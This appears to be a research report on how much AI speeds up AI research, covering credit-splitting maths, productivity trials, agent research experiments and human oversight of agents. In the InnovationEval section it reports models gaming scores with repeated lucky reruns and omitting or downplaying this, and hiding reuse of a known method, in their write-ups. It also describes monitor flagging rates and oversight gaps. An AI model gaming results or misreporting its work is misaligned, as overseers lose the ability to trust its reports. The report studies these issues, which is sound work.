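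Working separately, the parties would now produce a combined 80, which leaves 30 to divide equally. The researchers' share is 20 + 15 = 35, and the AI's is 60 + 15 = 75. The researchers' percentage of the total has fallen from 57.5% to 32%, even though they are no worse at research than before.

The loss from removing the AI has hardly changed, however, rising from 80% to 82% even though the AI now produces twelve times as much on its own. A company that only tested what happens without AI could miss most of this change. Experiments that remove one party nearly always remove the AI, because removing the people is much more expensive.

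If the AI made exactly 82.5 units alone, at the edge of full automation on Cotra's definition, the researchers would still get credit for 23.75 units, or 22% of the total. They would get some credit even after supremacy. Suppose the AI makes 120 units alone but only 110 with the researchers, because they slow it down. The researchers add 20 units if they join first and subtract 10 if they join second, so on average they get credit for 5, even though the work would go better without them. Doron-Arad and Mossel avoid such cases by assuming that an additional party never reduces the total. That is reasonable for a software library that one can ignore, but less so for a manager whose approval everyone has to wait for.

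### Who counts as a party

The examples so far have had two parties, but one could also count the people who built the AI, the people who wrote its training data, or whoever approved the result. The table below returns to the first example, with a total of 100, and adds one party at a time to the original two.

| Added party | Researchers | AI | Added party's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 42.5 | – |
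| The AI's makers | 45 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| A second copy of the AI | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| An approver with a veto | 35 | 27.5 | 37.5 |

The second row assumes that the AI and its makers contribute nothing to the project without each other. Their combined share is 55, while the AI alone had 42.5, so the researchers lose credit merely because the other side now counts as two parties. Counting the people who wrote the training data as another indispensable party would reduce the researchers' share further, to 38.75. But hardly any of those people is individually indispensable, since a model trained without one person's writing would presumably work just as well.

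A second copy of the AI has the opposite effect if either copy could do the whole job. Each copy is then replaceable, and the researchers' share rises to 70. Shapley's example of complements is a market in gloves, where a left and a right glove together are worth a dollar and a single glove is worth nothing. If one person has a left glove and another has a right, each gets 50 cents. If eight people have a right glove and only one has a left, the owner of the left glove gets 89 cents and the other eight share the remaining 11.

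The approver's share is the oddest. If the company's rules make unapproved work worthless, the approver gets 37.5, more than either the researchers or the AI, without doing any research. Similarly, in another of Shapley's examples, a landlord who owns a field but does no work on it gets half the crop if every labourer adds the same amount. A company that owns all the chips could claim a large share of its researchers' and agents' work in the same way.

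A defender of the method can reply that whom to count depends on the question. A forecaster who wants to know what more researchers or more agents would add can leave out the makers, because their work is already done either way. The approver gets a large share because the 100 units measure permission. If they instead measure how well the research works, signed off or not, an approver who never stops or corrects anything adds nothing and so gets no share. An approver who catches serious mistakes rightly gets one.

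This reply works less well for the researcher in the earlier training-cost example, who both asked the agent to make training cheaper and approved its recommendation. The removal test gives her ten minutes of approval no credit, because the agent would have recommended the same change anyway, but it gives her request all the credit, because there would have been no project without it. The request and the approval could be treated as two parties, which the mathematics allows, but the value of the request then depends on whether someone else would have made it the following week.

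Shapley showed that, in one model of farming, splitting the parties into smaller ones makes little difference if each was already small compared with the whole. This is somewhat reassuring for a project with thousands of contributors, but it doesn't help with one researcher and one AI, since neither is small.

### Values that nobody has measured

The calculation also depends on how much each party would produce alone, which companies rarely know. They can see the 100 units that people and AI produce together, but the 20 and the 5 are usually guesses.

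Shapley values are much easier to measure when all the parties are software, because one can rerun the project with some parties switched off. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a test that scored every combination of three AI agents working on medical questions. One can compute the Shapley values from these scores. Three agents form only seven combinations, but ten would form 1,023. The test also didn't cover the hard part of the problem, because the agents worked on separate pieces that didn't affect each other.

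*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses a method that takes less computation. It removes one agent at a time and credits that agent with the fall in the group's score. This is the removal test, which the paper presents as an approximation to the Shapley value. The approximation is poor for strong complements. In the first example, it would credit the AI with 80 units and the researchers with 95, though the total is only 100. The agent that plans and assigns the work is instead credited with a set multiple of its workers' average credit. Someone has to choose that multiple, so the value of direction is partly an assumption.

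People can't run the same year of research twice, but a trial can give some idea of what a party would do alone. *Intelligent Machines and Incomplete Information* (2024), which applies the Shapley value to two employees, interprets an employee's solo output as what they produce during a probation period. An AI company could similarly test its agents on a small project that no person touches. The result might not carry over to a whole laboratory, where mistakes have more time to accumulate.

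Rough estimates may be good enough, though. In a two-party project, a mistake in one party's solo value changes the shares by only half as much. Suppose the company knows that its researchers would make 20 units without AI, but knows only that the AI would make less than 20 without them. The AI's share is then between 40 and 50. That range is fairly narrow for dividing credit, even though the company still couldn't tell whether its AI had passed adequacy.

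### What the shares reward

Doron-Arad and Mossel show that if people know in advance how credit will be divided, they may choose a much worse result to get more credit. Suppose a researcher can either solve a problem by herself, with a result worth 1, or accept an agent's solution worth 100 to which she adds nothing. The Shapley value gives her a credit of 1 for the first option and none for the second, so she gets more credit by working alone. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that other rules have the same flaw if they distribute exactly the whole value, give nothing to parties that never contribute, and don't give extra credit for overlapping contributions.

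Dropping the condition on overlap can remove the flaw. One rule that then works divides the credit equally among everyone who could have contributed to any available version of the result. Under this rule, the researcher would get 50 for accepting the agent's solution and only 0.5 for doing the work herself. This is closer to a list of acknowledgements, which names the contributors without giving each a number. The drawback is that someone who could have added very little gets as much credit as someone who did nearly everything.

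### Credit and answerability

Shares also can't show whether an AI was a tool or an author. Suppose that farmers without machines could grow 5% of today's crop, and machines without farmers could grow nothing. The farmers' share is then 52.5% and the machines' is 47.5%. The machines' share is larger than the AI's in the first example, although nobody thinks of a tractor as the author of a harvest. A large share only means that the work depends heavily on something, and work can depend heavily on electricity too.

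The shares also don't determine who is answerable, meaning who must explain the work, correct it and take the blame if it goes wrong. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, gives the example of a scientist who reviews a paper and submits objections that an AI wrote and the scientist cannot defend. A perfect record of who contributed what would show where the objections came from, but not who was prepared to answer for them. Dividing blame by contribution can also be unfair. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that methods based on the Shapley value tend to put too much blame on whoever contributed more. Their alternative also considers what each party could have been expected to know.

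The Shapley value was never meant to settle questions about accountability, but the share it assigns can still be useful evidence. Ye accepts that records of contribution can inform decisions about accountability. If removing an approver would have changed nothing in a hundred projects, and some of those projects turned out to be faulty, there is good reason to ask whether the approver was checking the work at all.

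## What happens when the AI or the human is taken away

No AI company has reported removing its agents or its researchers to measure how much progress would slow. Researchers have run smaller experiments in which programmers did some of their usual work without AI, or agents worked on research questions for days without human guidance.

### Programmers without their AI tools

The best-known experiment of the first kind is now mostly of historical interest, because it tested the tools of early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on their large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and help improve. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. For nearly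 every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude models of the time.

The programmers wrote their lists before the coin flips for a reason. AI can increase the number of lines or of separate changes without getting more done, so a trial that counts either may find a gain where there is none. Here AI couldn't affect what counted as a task, and the only question was how long each one took:

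change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, so a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119. The programmers had predicted 76 minutes, and after the trial they still thought it had been about 80. Experts in economics had predicted 61 minutes, and experts in machine learning 62.

The slowdown is not very certain, since the confidence interval runs from +2% to +39%. The programmers' mistake is better supported, because even at the bottom of that interval, people who believed AI had saved them a fifth of their time had saved none. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. They also warn against applying the result to other settings, because these programmers knew their code extremely well and their projects had strict standards. More than half of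 the programmers had never used Cursor before.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why it didn't work in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The raw results suggest a speed-up, with the original programmers taking 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals (−38% to +9%, and −15% to +9%) include zero. The problem was that programmers increasingly refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

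A few missing tasks can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a programmer has nine ordinary tasks, which each take two hours by hand and ten minutes less with AI, and one task that AI shortens from 20 hours to 2. AI cuts her total working time roughly in half, but if she submits only the nine ordinary tasks, the measured time saving is 8%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. One programmer finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something unrelated while an agent was running, and then couldn't say how long the original task had taken. METR thinks AI was likely speeding these programmers up by early 2026 and that its figures are probably a lower bound, but it calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the effect.

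A removal test becomes harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people agree to work without it. Their refusal is some evidence that AI helps them, but it may also show that they enjoy using it. One of the original programmers was torn about joining the second trial because they enjoyed working with AI. In a survey for OpenAI's second report on research acceleration, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep frontier coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These are large sacrifices, but they were hypothetical, and researchers might not accept them in practice.

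Another way around the refusals is to replace a good model with a weaker one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. All of them had eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a narrower purpose, so the task was AI research rather than general programming. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The design can't show how either group would have done without AI, but it does show that much of the result depended on the model.

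### What people say about their own gains

In surveys, people can estimate their uplift, meaning how much more they produce with AI than they would without it, while keeping their tools. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, let them produce about four times as much. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which was meant to exclude extra work they took on only because AI made it easy.

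Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than its poll found, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR has found that programmers can overestimate their gains. It still finds the overall claim plausible. The 2025 trial doesn't refute it, because the tools had changed a great deal in a year. But even right after finishing their tasks, people in the trial misjudged whether AI had made them faster or slower, and the poll's respondents had to imagine working without tools that many of them used every day.

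The answer also depends on what people are asked to compare. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and asked how much more value they created with AI rather than how much time they saved. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand. She has saved nine hours if she would have built it anyway; otherwise, she has gained a chart that wasn't worth ten hours of work to her. In METR's summary, the median respondent reported creating 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI, and METR gives reasons to be sceptical even of that.

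Estimates from records of the work are also affected by which tasks people choose to give the AI. In January 2026, METR analysed transcripts of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code and estimated that the tasks would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without it. The analysis describes these figures as a soft upper bound and the true productivity gain as substantially lower, because people use the agent for tasks it is good at, including some they would otherwise have skipped.

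Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 also cited a staff survey, on how employees used Claude Opus 4.6, to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research. METR reviewed the argument and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the response options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that it had automated any important field.

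METR also objected to the argument as a whole. Anthropic had considered whether the model could fully automate research, but AI could add to the risk before then by speeding up research a great deal. Asking survey respondents only whether AI can replace a researcher would miss this speedup.

### The pace of a whole company

By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were giving much higher estimates. The Indian Express reports that, in informal polls and interviews, people with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because an individual's gain is not the same as the company's.

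During its eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR directly examined how much the company's progress had sped up. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own index of benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

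These numbers allow a rough removal test for the whole company. If the earlier pace is 1, the present pace is 1.9. If AI accounts for 80% of the additional 0.9, it contributes 0.72, and without it the pace would fall by nearly 40%, to about 1.2. This probably understates what Anthropic would lose without any AI, because its staff already had some help from AI during the earlier period, which began in March 2024.

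Staff could be 12 times as productive at part of their work while the company as a whole works only about twice as fast. Suppose AI speeds up half of the work twelvefold and leaves the rest unchanged. Work that used to take 100 days then takes 50 days plus about 4, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast overall. Anthropic has already run into a limit of this sort, because its people can't review code as fast as its agents write it.

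The company-wide figure is also uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear answers, on which AI may improve faster than on messier work. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

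### Agents asked to invent a training method

Taking the people away is easier on a small scale, since an agent can work alone. Epoch AI built a test called InnovationEval to find out whether agents can invent something comparable to a human discovery. Owen and Bye (2026) describe the first results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. They picked Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) as the human discovery for comparison. SDPO is a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It is a form of post-training, which follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text and improves its performance on particular tasks.

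Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper. Each received 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method, and had to find a new method that scored better. They had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the answer. They had to do everything themselves, from having ideas to interpreting the results and deciding when to stop.

Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain by a generous measure, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar running times and excluded improvements outside the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from Sol reusing earlier methods, so it is doubtful that either model invented anything useful.

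Both models nevertheless reported success. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Training involves chance, so two runs of the same method rarely get exactly the same score. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. A method that does nothing can therefore look like an improvement. The transcripts show that both models knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that the point was "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model), but its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods at length without making clear that these did little or relied on existing work.

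Owen and Bye don't decide whether the models were cheating or confused. Either way, a person would have to check all of an agent's results, which removes part of the benefit of using one. Reading the report would not be enough. The researcher in the invented example spent ten minutes on a summary, and she could not have learned about the reruns from a write-up like Sol's.

Carrying out a known idea was also a problem for the models. Owen and Bye could test this because newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, came out before the study was finished. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its write-up didn't mention SDPO, although the model had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these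 attempts matched the original result.

The 15% figure compares the models with SDPO, a published success, rather than with an ordinary researcher. Most ideas that people try in AI research never get that far, and a typical human team with the same 3,000 hours might also have fallen well short of SDPO. The result still shows that these models, working alone, could not reliably produce the kind of advance reported in a good paper.

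### Agents asked a researcher's question

Many research questions, unlike the search for a better training method, have no score to beat. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two such questions. They took them from papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was trained on. An agent got the question behind each paper and six days to answer it, with $3,000 for model use, additional money for chips, and full access to the internet, where the answer was not yet available. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

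The persona paper scored 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the other paper scored 1 ("Strong Reject"). Yet the agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had done nearly all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agent, and later extended the deadline and asked for a more readable draft. Nine of the eleven study collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

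The agents also had decent ideas, which the authors recognised as similar to their own first approaches, but gave them up too quickly. One had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both started by testing their most ambitious hypothesis on small or artificial datasets and dropped it when the result was negative. Within ten hours they had abandoned their most ambitious goals, and neither fundamentally changed direction after that. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, objected that an agent had concluded from a few unsuccessful signals that no useful signal existed. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

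Running an experiment without crashes is different from getting a new method to work. This may explain why the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study could do the engineering while the models in InnovationEval struggled to rebuild a method they knew. When an experiment fails, someone has to decide whether the idea was wrong or the test was poor. Fable 5.1 gave up on a method that human researchers had already shown to work, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents gave up on hypotheses they had barely tested.

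Criticism didn't help the agents much. They could send their drafts to other AI systems for review, and the AI reviewer built into the set-up never recommended accepting a paper. The reviews included many of the objections that the human authors later made, but mixed in with minor ones. A person might have concluded that the data were unsuitable and started again, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims until the papers were hard to read.

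Two papers are a very small sample. The authors who graded them were not neutral, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had spent months answering the same question themselves. Ordinary peer review is inconsistent too. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. Inconsistency over borderline papers probably matters less here, since the two papers scored 1 and 2 out of 6 and both exceeded the conference's page limit. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures.

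Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their experiments, whereas Owen and Bye found misleading claims from both of their models. The difference may come from the goals. A model that has to beat a number can rerun until it gets lucky, while an agent that has to convince a reviewer gains less from that. But the studies used different models and instructions, so this is only a guess.

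### Agents with a good way to keep score

In Anthropic's experiment on supervision, AI agents closed 97% of the gap between the weaker model and the stronger one, while the two human researchers closed 23%.

The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, while two people working normal hours for a week put in about 80. With equal time, the researchers would presumably have closed more of the gap, though it is impossible to say how much. The difference may not matter to a company, because it can run many agents in parallel more easily than it can hire ten times as many researchers.

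The scoring rules matter more, because people had decided in advance what would count as a better answer. The agents could try something, see the score and try again. Kirgis and colleagues classify this experiment, like most other demonstrations of agents doing AI research, as one with an automatic score. In their own study, the work included deciding what evidence would settle the question.

Anthropic gives another example of what agents can do with a clear score. It gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness tests. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these numbers depend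 on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves, so the result doesn't mean that real training would become 52 times as fast.

But the agents failed on InnovationEval, which also had a score, so a score alone isn't enough. Two differences seem important. A program's running time is quick to measure and nearly the same every time, so an agent can test many small changes and trust the results, while a training method takes long runs to test and chance affects the outcome. InnovationEval also started from a strong existing method, which left less room for easy gains than a deliberately unoptimised program would.

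Even a reliable score covers only what its designers thought to measure. Anthropic's supervision method scored 97% on the task as people had written it, but it was less useful for what they cared about because it didn't transfer cleanly to full-size production models. Finding this out required another test, outside the agents' original task.

### Who picks the better next step

A person can also share the research with an agent and decide at each point what to try next. In Anthropic's test of these decisions, Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time when the researcher had taken a detour, but the models won only about 20% of the time when the researcher had chosen well.

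In the first result, the 64% figure can't show how much of Claude's success required good judgement, because Anthropic selected the moments by how the researcher had done. A suggestion to do nearly anything else might beat a researcher's detour fairly often. Similarly, a weaker chess player asked to replace the moves that lost a stronger player's games would often do better, since almost any other move would avoid the known mistake.

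The second set has the opposite bias, since it contains only moments when the researcher was hard to beat. The overall result would depend on how often researchers choose badly in ordinary work, which Anthropic hasn't reported. If *p* is the share of poor choices, and the two sets are typical of poor and good choices, then

Claude's overall win rate = 0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*)

| Share of researchers' choices that are poor | Claude's overall win rate |
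|---|---|
| 10% | 24% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 70% | 51% |

Claude would win half the time only if nearly 70% of the researchers' choices were poor, and Anthropic's researchers are unlikely to be wrong that often. The formula is crude, since many real choices are neither clearly good nor clearly poor, but it shows why the 64% figure is not evidence that Claude has better research judgement than the people it works with.

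The judge, also a Claude model, is another source of error. It could see how each session ended. In the first set, the ending showed that the researcher's detour had led nowhere, but nobody had tried Claude's alternative, which might have led nowhere too. Seeing the outcome would tend to help Claude in the first set and hurt it in the second, where the researcher's choice had worked.

The test is more useful for comparing models with each other, because they all faced the same moments. The selection of those moments affected the earlier 51% and the later 64% alike, so the improvement is probably real. To benefit from it, a researcher would still have to know when to prefer the model's suggestion, and if she could tell that she was about to take a detour, she would need the suggestion less.

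### The steps that people still do

Agents and people share the engineering, so the work doesn't divide cleanly into engineering for agents and thinking for people. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. In a breakdown by kind of task, agents succeeded alone in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs, but in only 35% when they launched them and 25% when they wrote code for the systems that run finished models. All three are engineering, and people still had a part in most of the launches and most of that code.

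The clearest human contribution in these experiments is judging what a result means. People noticed that a negative result came from a bad test and that an improvement came from repeated runs. They could tell which of a dozen criticisms was fatal. Agents had trouble with these decisions, which come up throughout a project, even when they had plenty of time and money left. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's findings similarly, saying that AI was speeding up the company's research but couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

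People also chose the problem every time. The original authors wrote the questions for Kirgis and colleagues, Owen and Bye set the task in InnovationEval, and Anthropic chose the problem of supervision. No agent had to find a question worth six days of work, so these experiments can't show whether the research would have been worse if an agent had picked the question, or by how much.

Anthropic argues that much of this human work may matter less than it seems, because AI research rarely advances through great new ideas. It says most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents are already good at. If so, the failures in Kirgis and colleagues' study concern a kind of research that companies need only occasionally. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended research and how much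 is steady improvement against a fixed measure. If it is mostly steady improvement, the supervision experiment is a better guide than the two rejected papers to what would happen without people.

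## When human approval is only formal

In nearly all the cases so far, a person accepted the result, even when agents had done everything between the question and the report. The value of that acceptance depends on whether the person would have rejected the result if something had been wrong. Approval is only formal if the person would have given it whether or not the work was sound.

The same approval can be a real check on one fault and only a formality for another. If the agent in the invented example had left lucky reruns out of its report, as one model did in InnovationEval, the researcher would probably have approved the change, however careful she was. Her approval would have been only formal for that omission, though she might well have refused an absurd result.

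### From every line to the budget

As agents produce more work, people tend to check it less closely. The change is gradual, and one company can be at several stages of it at once.

| What the person does | What the person still knows | What the person could still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every line | How the work proceeds, and usually why | Any single mistake |
| Checks samples | Roughly how often the work goes wrong | Faults common enough to turn up in a sample |
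| Reads a summary | What the agent reports, and whether it hangs together | A bad idea or an implausible result |
| Sees only what an automated reviewer flags | Which cases set off the reviewer | The flagged cases |
| Approves goals and budgets alone | The purpose, the cost and the final scores | The whole project, but no particular step in it |

Even people who read every line miss things. Anthropic's engineers let through the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. When Anthropic later tried its automated reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of those bugs.

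Some researchers have largely given up reading code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". A pseudonymous colleague recalls that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

Sampling works well for common faults and badly for rare ones. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many randomly chosen pieces of work an auditor must examine to have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If a quarter of the pieces would fail, 17 are enough, but if only 5% would, the auditor must examine 90. If the researcher in the example had read 17 of the agent's 300 experiments, she would have had a good chance of noticing widespread sloppiness, but only a 6% chance of reading the one experiment the recommendation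 depended on.

A researcher who reviews only an AI agent's summary relies on the agent for evidence about its own work. The researcher can judge whether the argument makes sense, but not whether the experiments happened as the agent describes them.

At the fourth stage, software scans everything and people read what it sends them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company oversees its agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 of them were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. According to Mint, a monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. That month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines the transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person.

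Business Today reports that the second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. That implies between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, so the system shows a person about one in every one or two million. Reading them all, at five minutes each, would take more than 100,000 full-time staff. Reading only the flagged ones would take about 200, which is expensive but possible.

Whoever gave an agent its task presumably looks at some of the output, so people read more than the 50 escalated cases. The monitors also have a narrower purpose than review. Mint reports that Anthropic designed the system to catch immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. It probably wouldn't flag a harmless but badly designed experiment.

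Bodkin and colleagues also cite Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. He describes the last stage as one in which agents start most of the other agents, while a person steers "by intent" and monitors "by exception". He places Anthropic one step before this. Choosing the goal seems to be the part people keep longest. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that, in a typical one, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

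### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues give a definition of oversight that has two parts. People have oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it, for instance by reviewing an agent's output for errors. Someone who understands a project but can't change it lacks oversight, as does someone who can cancel it but has no idea what it involves. The oversight gap is then a difference:

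oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Chan and colleagues distinguish the oversight a company achieves from its capacity for oversight, which includes expertise, staff and monitoring tools. A company may leave capacity unused because of cost or negligence. If it could pay 200 people to read flagged transcripts but decides not to, its capacity is greater than the oversight it achieves, even if the decision is wise.

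AI can widen the gap or narrow it. Agents produce more work to check, and faster progress can raise the stakes of each decision. People who no longer do the work by hand may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. But agents leave much fuller records than people do, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would hardly accept. If AI systems eventually make fewer mistakes than people, their work will also need less checking. So less human review doesn't prove that the gap has grown.

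Agents could also give people more time for review, if people use the time they save that way. At Anthropic, where human code review has become a bottleneck, at least some of the saved time has gone into producing more.

Chan and colleagues propose using software that classifies researchers' on-screen activity to measure how they spend their time. A company could then see whether the share of time spent reviewing AI output was keeping up with the amount of output. The software would miss time a researcher spends thinking about a problem on the way home, and it couldn't distinguish careful reading from skimming. It would also raise privacy concerns.

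Chan and colleagues propose a short survey for each high-stakes decision, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. It would ask whether AI supplied the options, provided the analysis, drafted the memo, or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. It would also ask what oversight people exercised over the AI. The researcher in the example would have to tick nearly every box. Chan and colleagues expect that some respondents would understate AI's part to protect their reputations. The answers also wouldn't show whether the decision was good.

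### Review at a company that doubled its output

The most detailed record of how AI affects code review comes from a medium-sized business-to-business software company, not an AI laboratory. In June 2025 its technology chief set a one-year goal of using AI to double the number of changes each engineer merged per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there and 196,212 proposed changes. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

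| | Early in the study | Late in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer commented | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Changes merged | 91% | 85% |

The company's number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only to 1.5 times. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but silently approved about twice as many. With more reviewers, the company probably got about 50% more commented reviews. But the number of changes on which nobody commented roughly quadrupled, because their share rose from 61% to 79% while the total roughly tripled.

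An approval without comments isn't necessarily a formality, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and find nothing wrong. The changes the company labelled as AI-written also drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. So people still seem to have engaged with AI-written code when they looked at it. This is only a correlation, because the labelled changes may have differed in other ways.

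The quality figures changed little. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%, and reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) became slightly rarer as a share of the total. Perhaps the AI reviewers replaced the human ones without much loss, or perhaps much of the human review was already a formality, so losing it would do little harm. Even before the increase, half of all changes had received only a silent approval.

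The figures aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right. He and colleagues treat them as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that counting reverts and quick fixes misses defects that surface late and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The merge rate is a particularly weak sign of quality here because the company had changed who, or what, decided what to merge. It had also given its engineers unlimited AI budgets and had many new projects, so other companies may fare worse.

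Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in public AI projects run by 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from the median regular contributor rose by 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their former level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. By a rough calculation from these figures, total comments per contributor stayed about the same or rose by up to 30%. Comments per line could also have fallen because AI writes longer or cleaner code. Still, people in both studies seem to have given about as much attention as before, or somewhat more, to much more work.

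### How much an approval adds

An approval is evidence that work is sound only if the approver is less likely to approve unsound work. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

posterior odds that the work is sound = prior odds × P(approve if sound) / P(approve if unsound)

Suppose that 90% of an agent's work is sound, so the prior odds are 9 to 1. Two approvers each pass 98% of the sound work but differ in how much unsound work they pass.

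| | Nearly formal approver | Discerning approver |
|---|---|---|
| Passes sound work | 98% | 98% |
| Passes unsound work | 95% | 30% |
| Ratio of the two | 1.03 | 3.27 |
| Odds after approval | 9.3 to 1 | 29.4 to 1 |
| Probability that approved work is sound | 90.3% | 96.7% |
| Share of all work approved | 97.7% | 91.2% |

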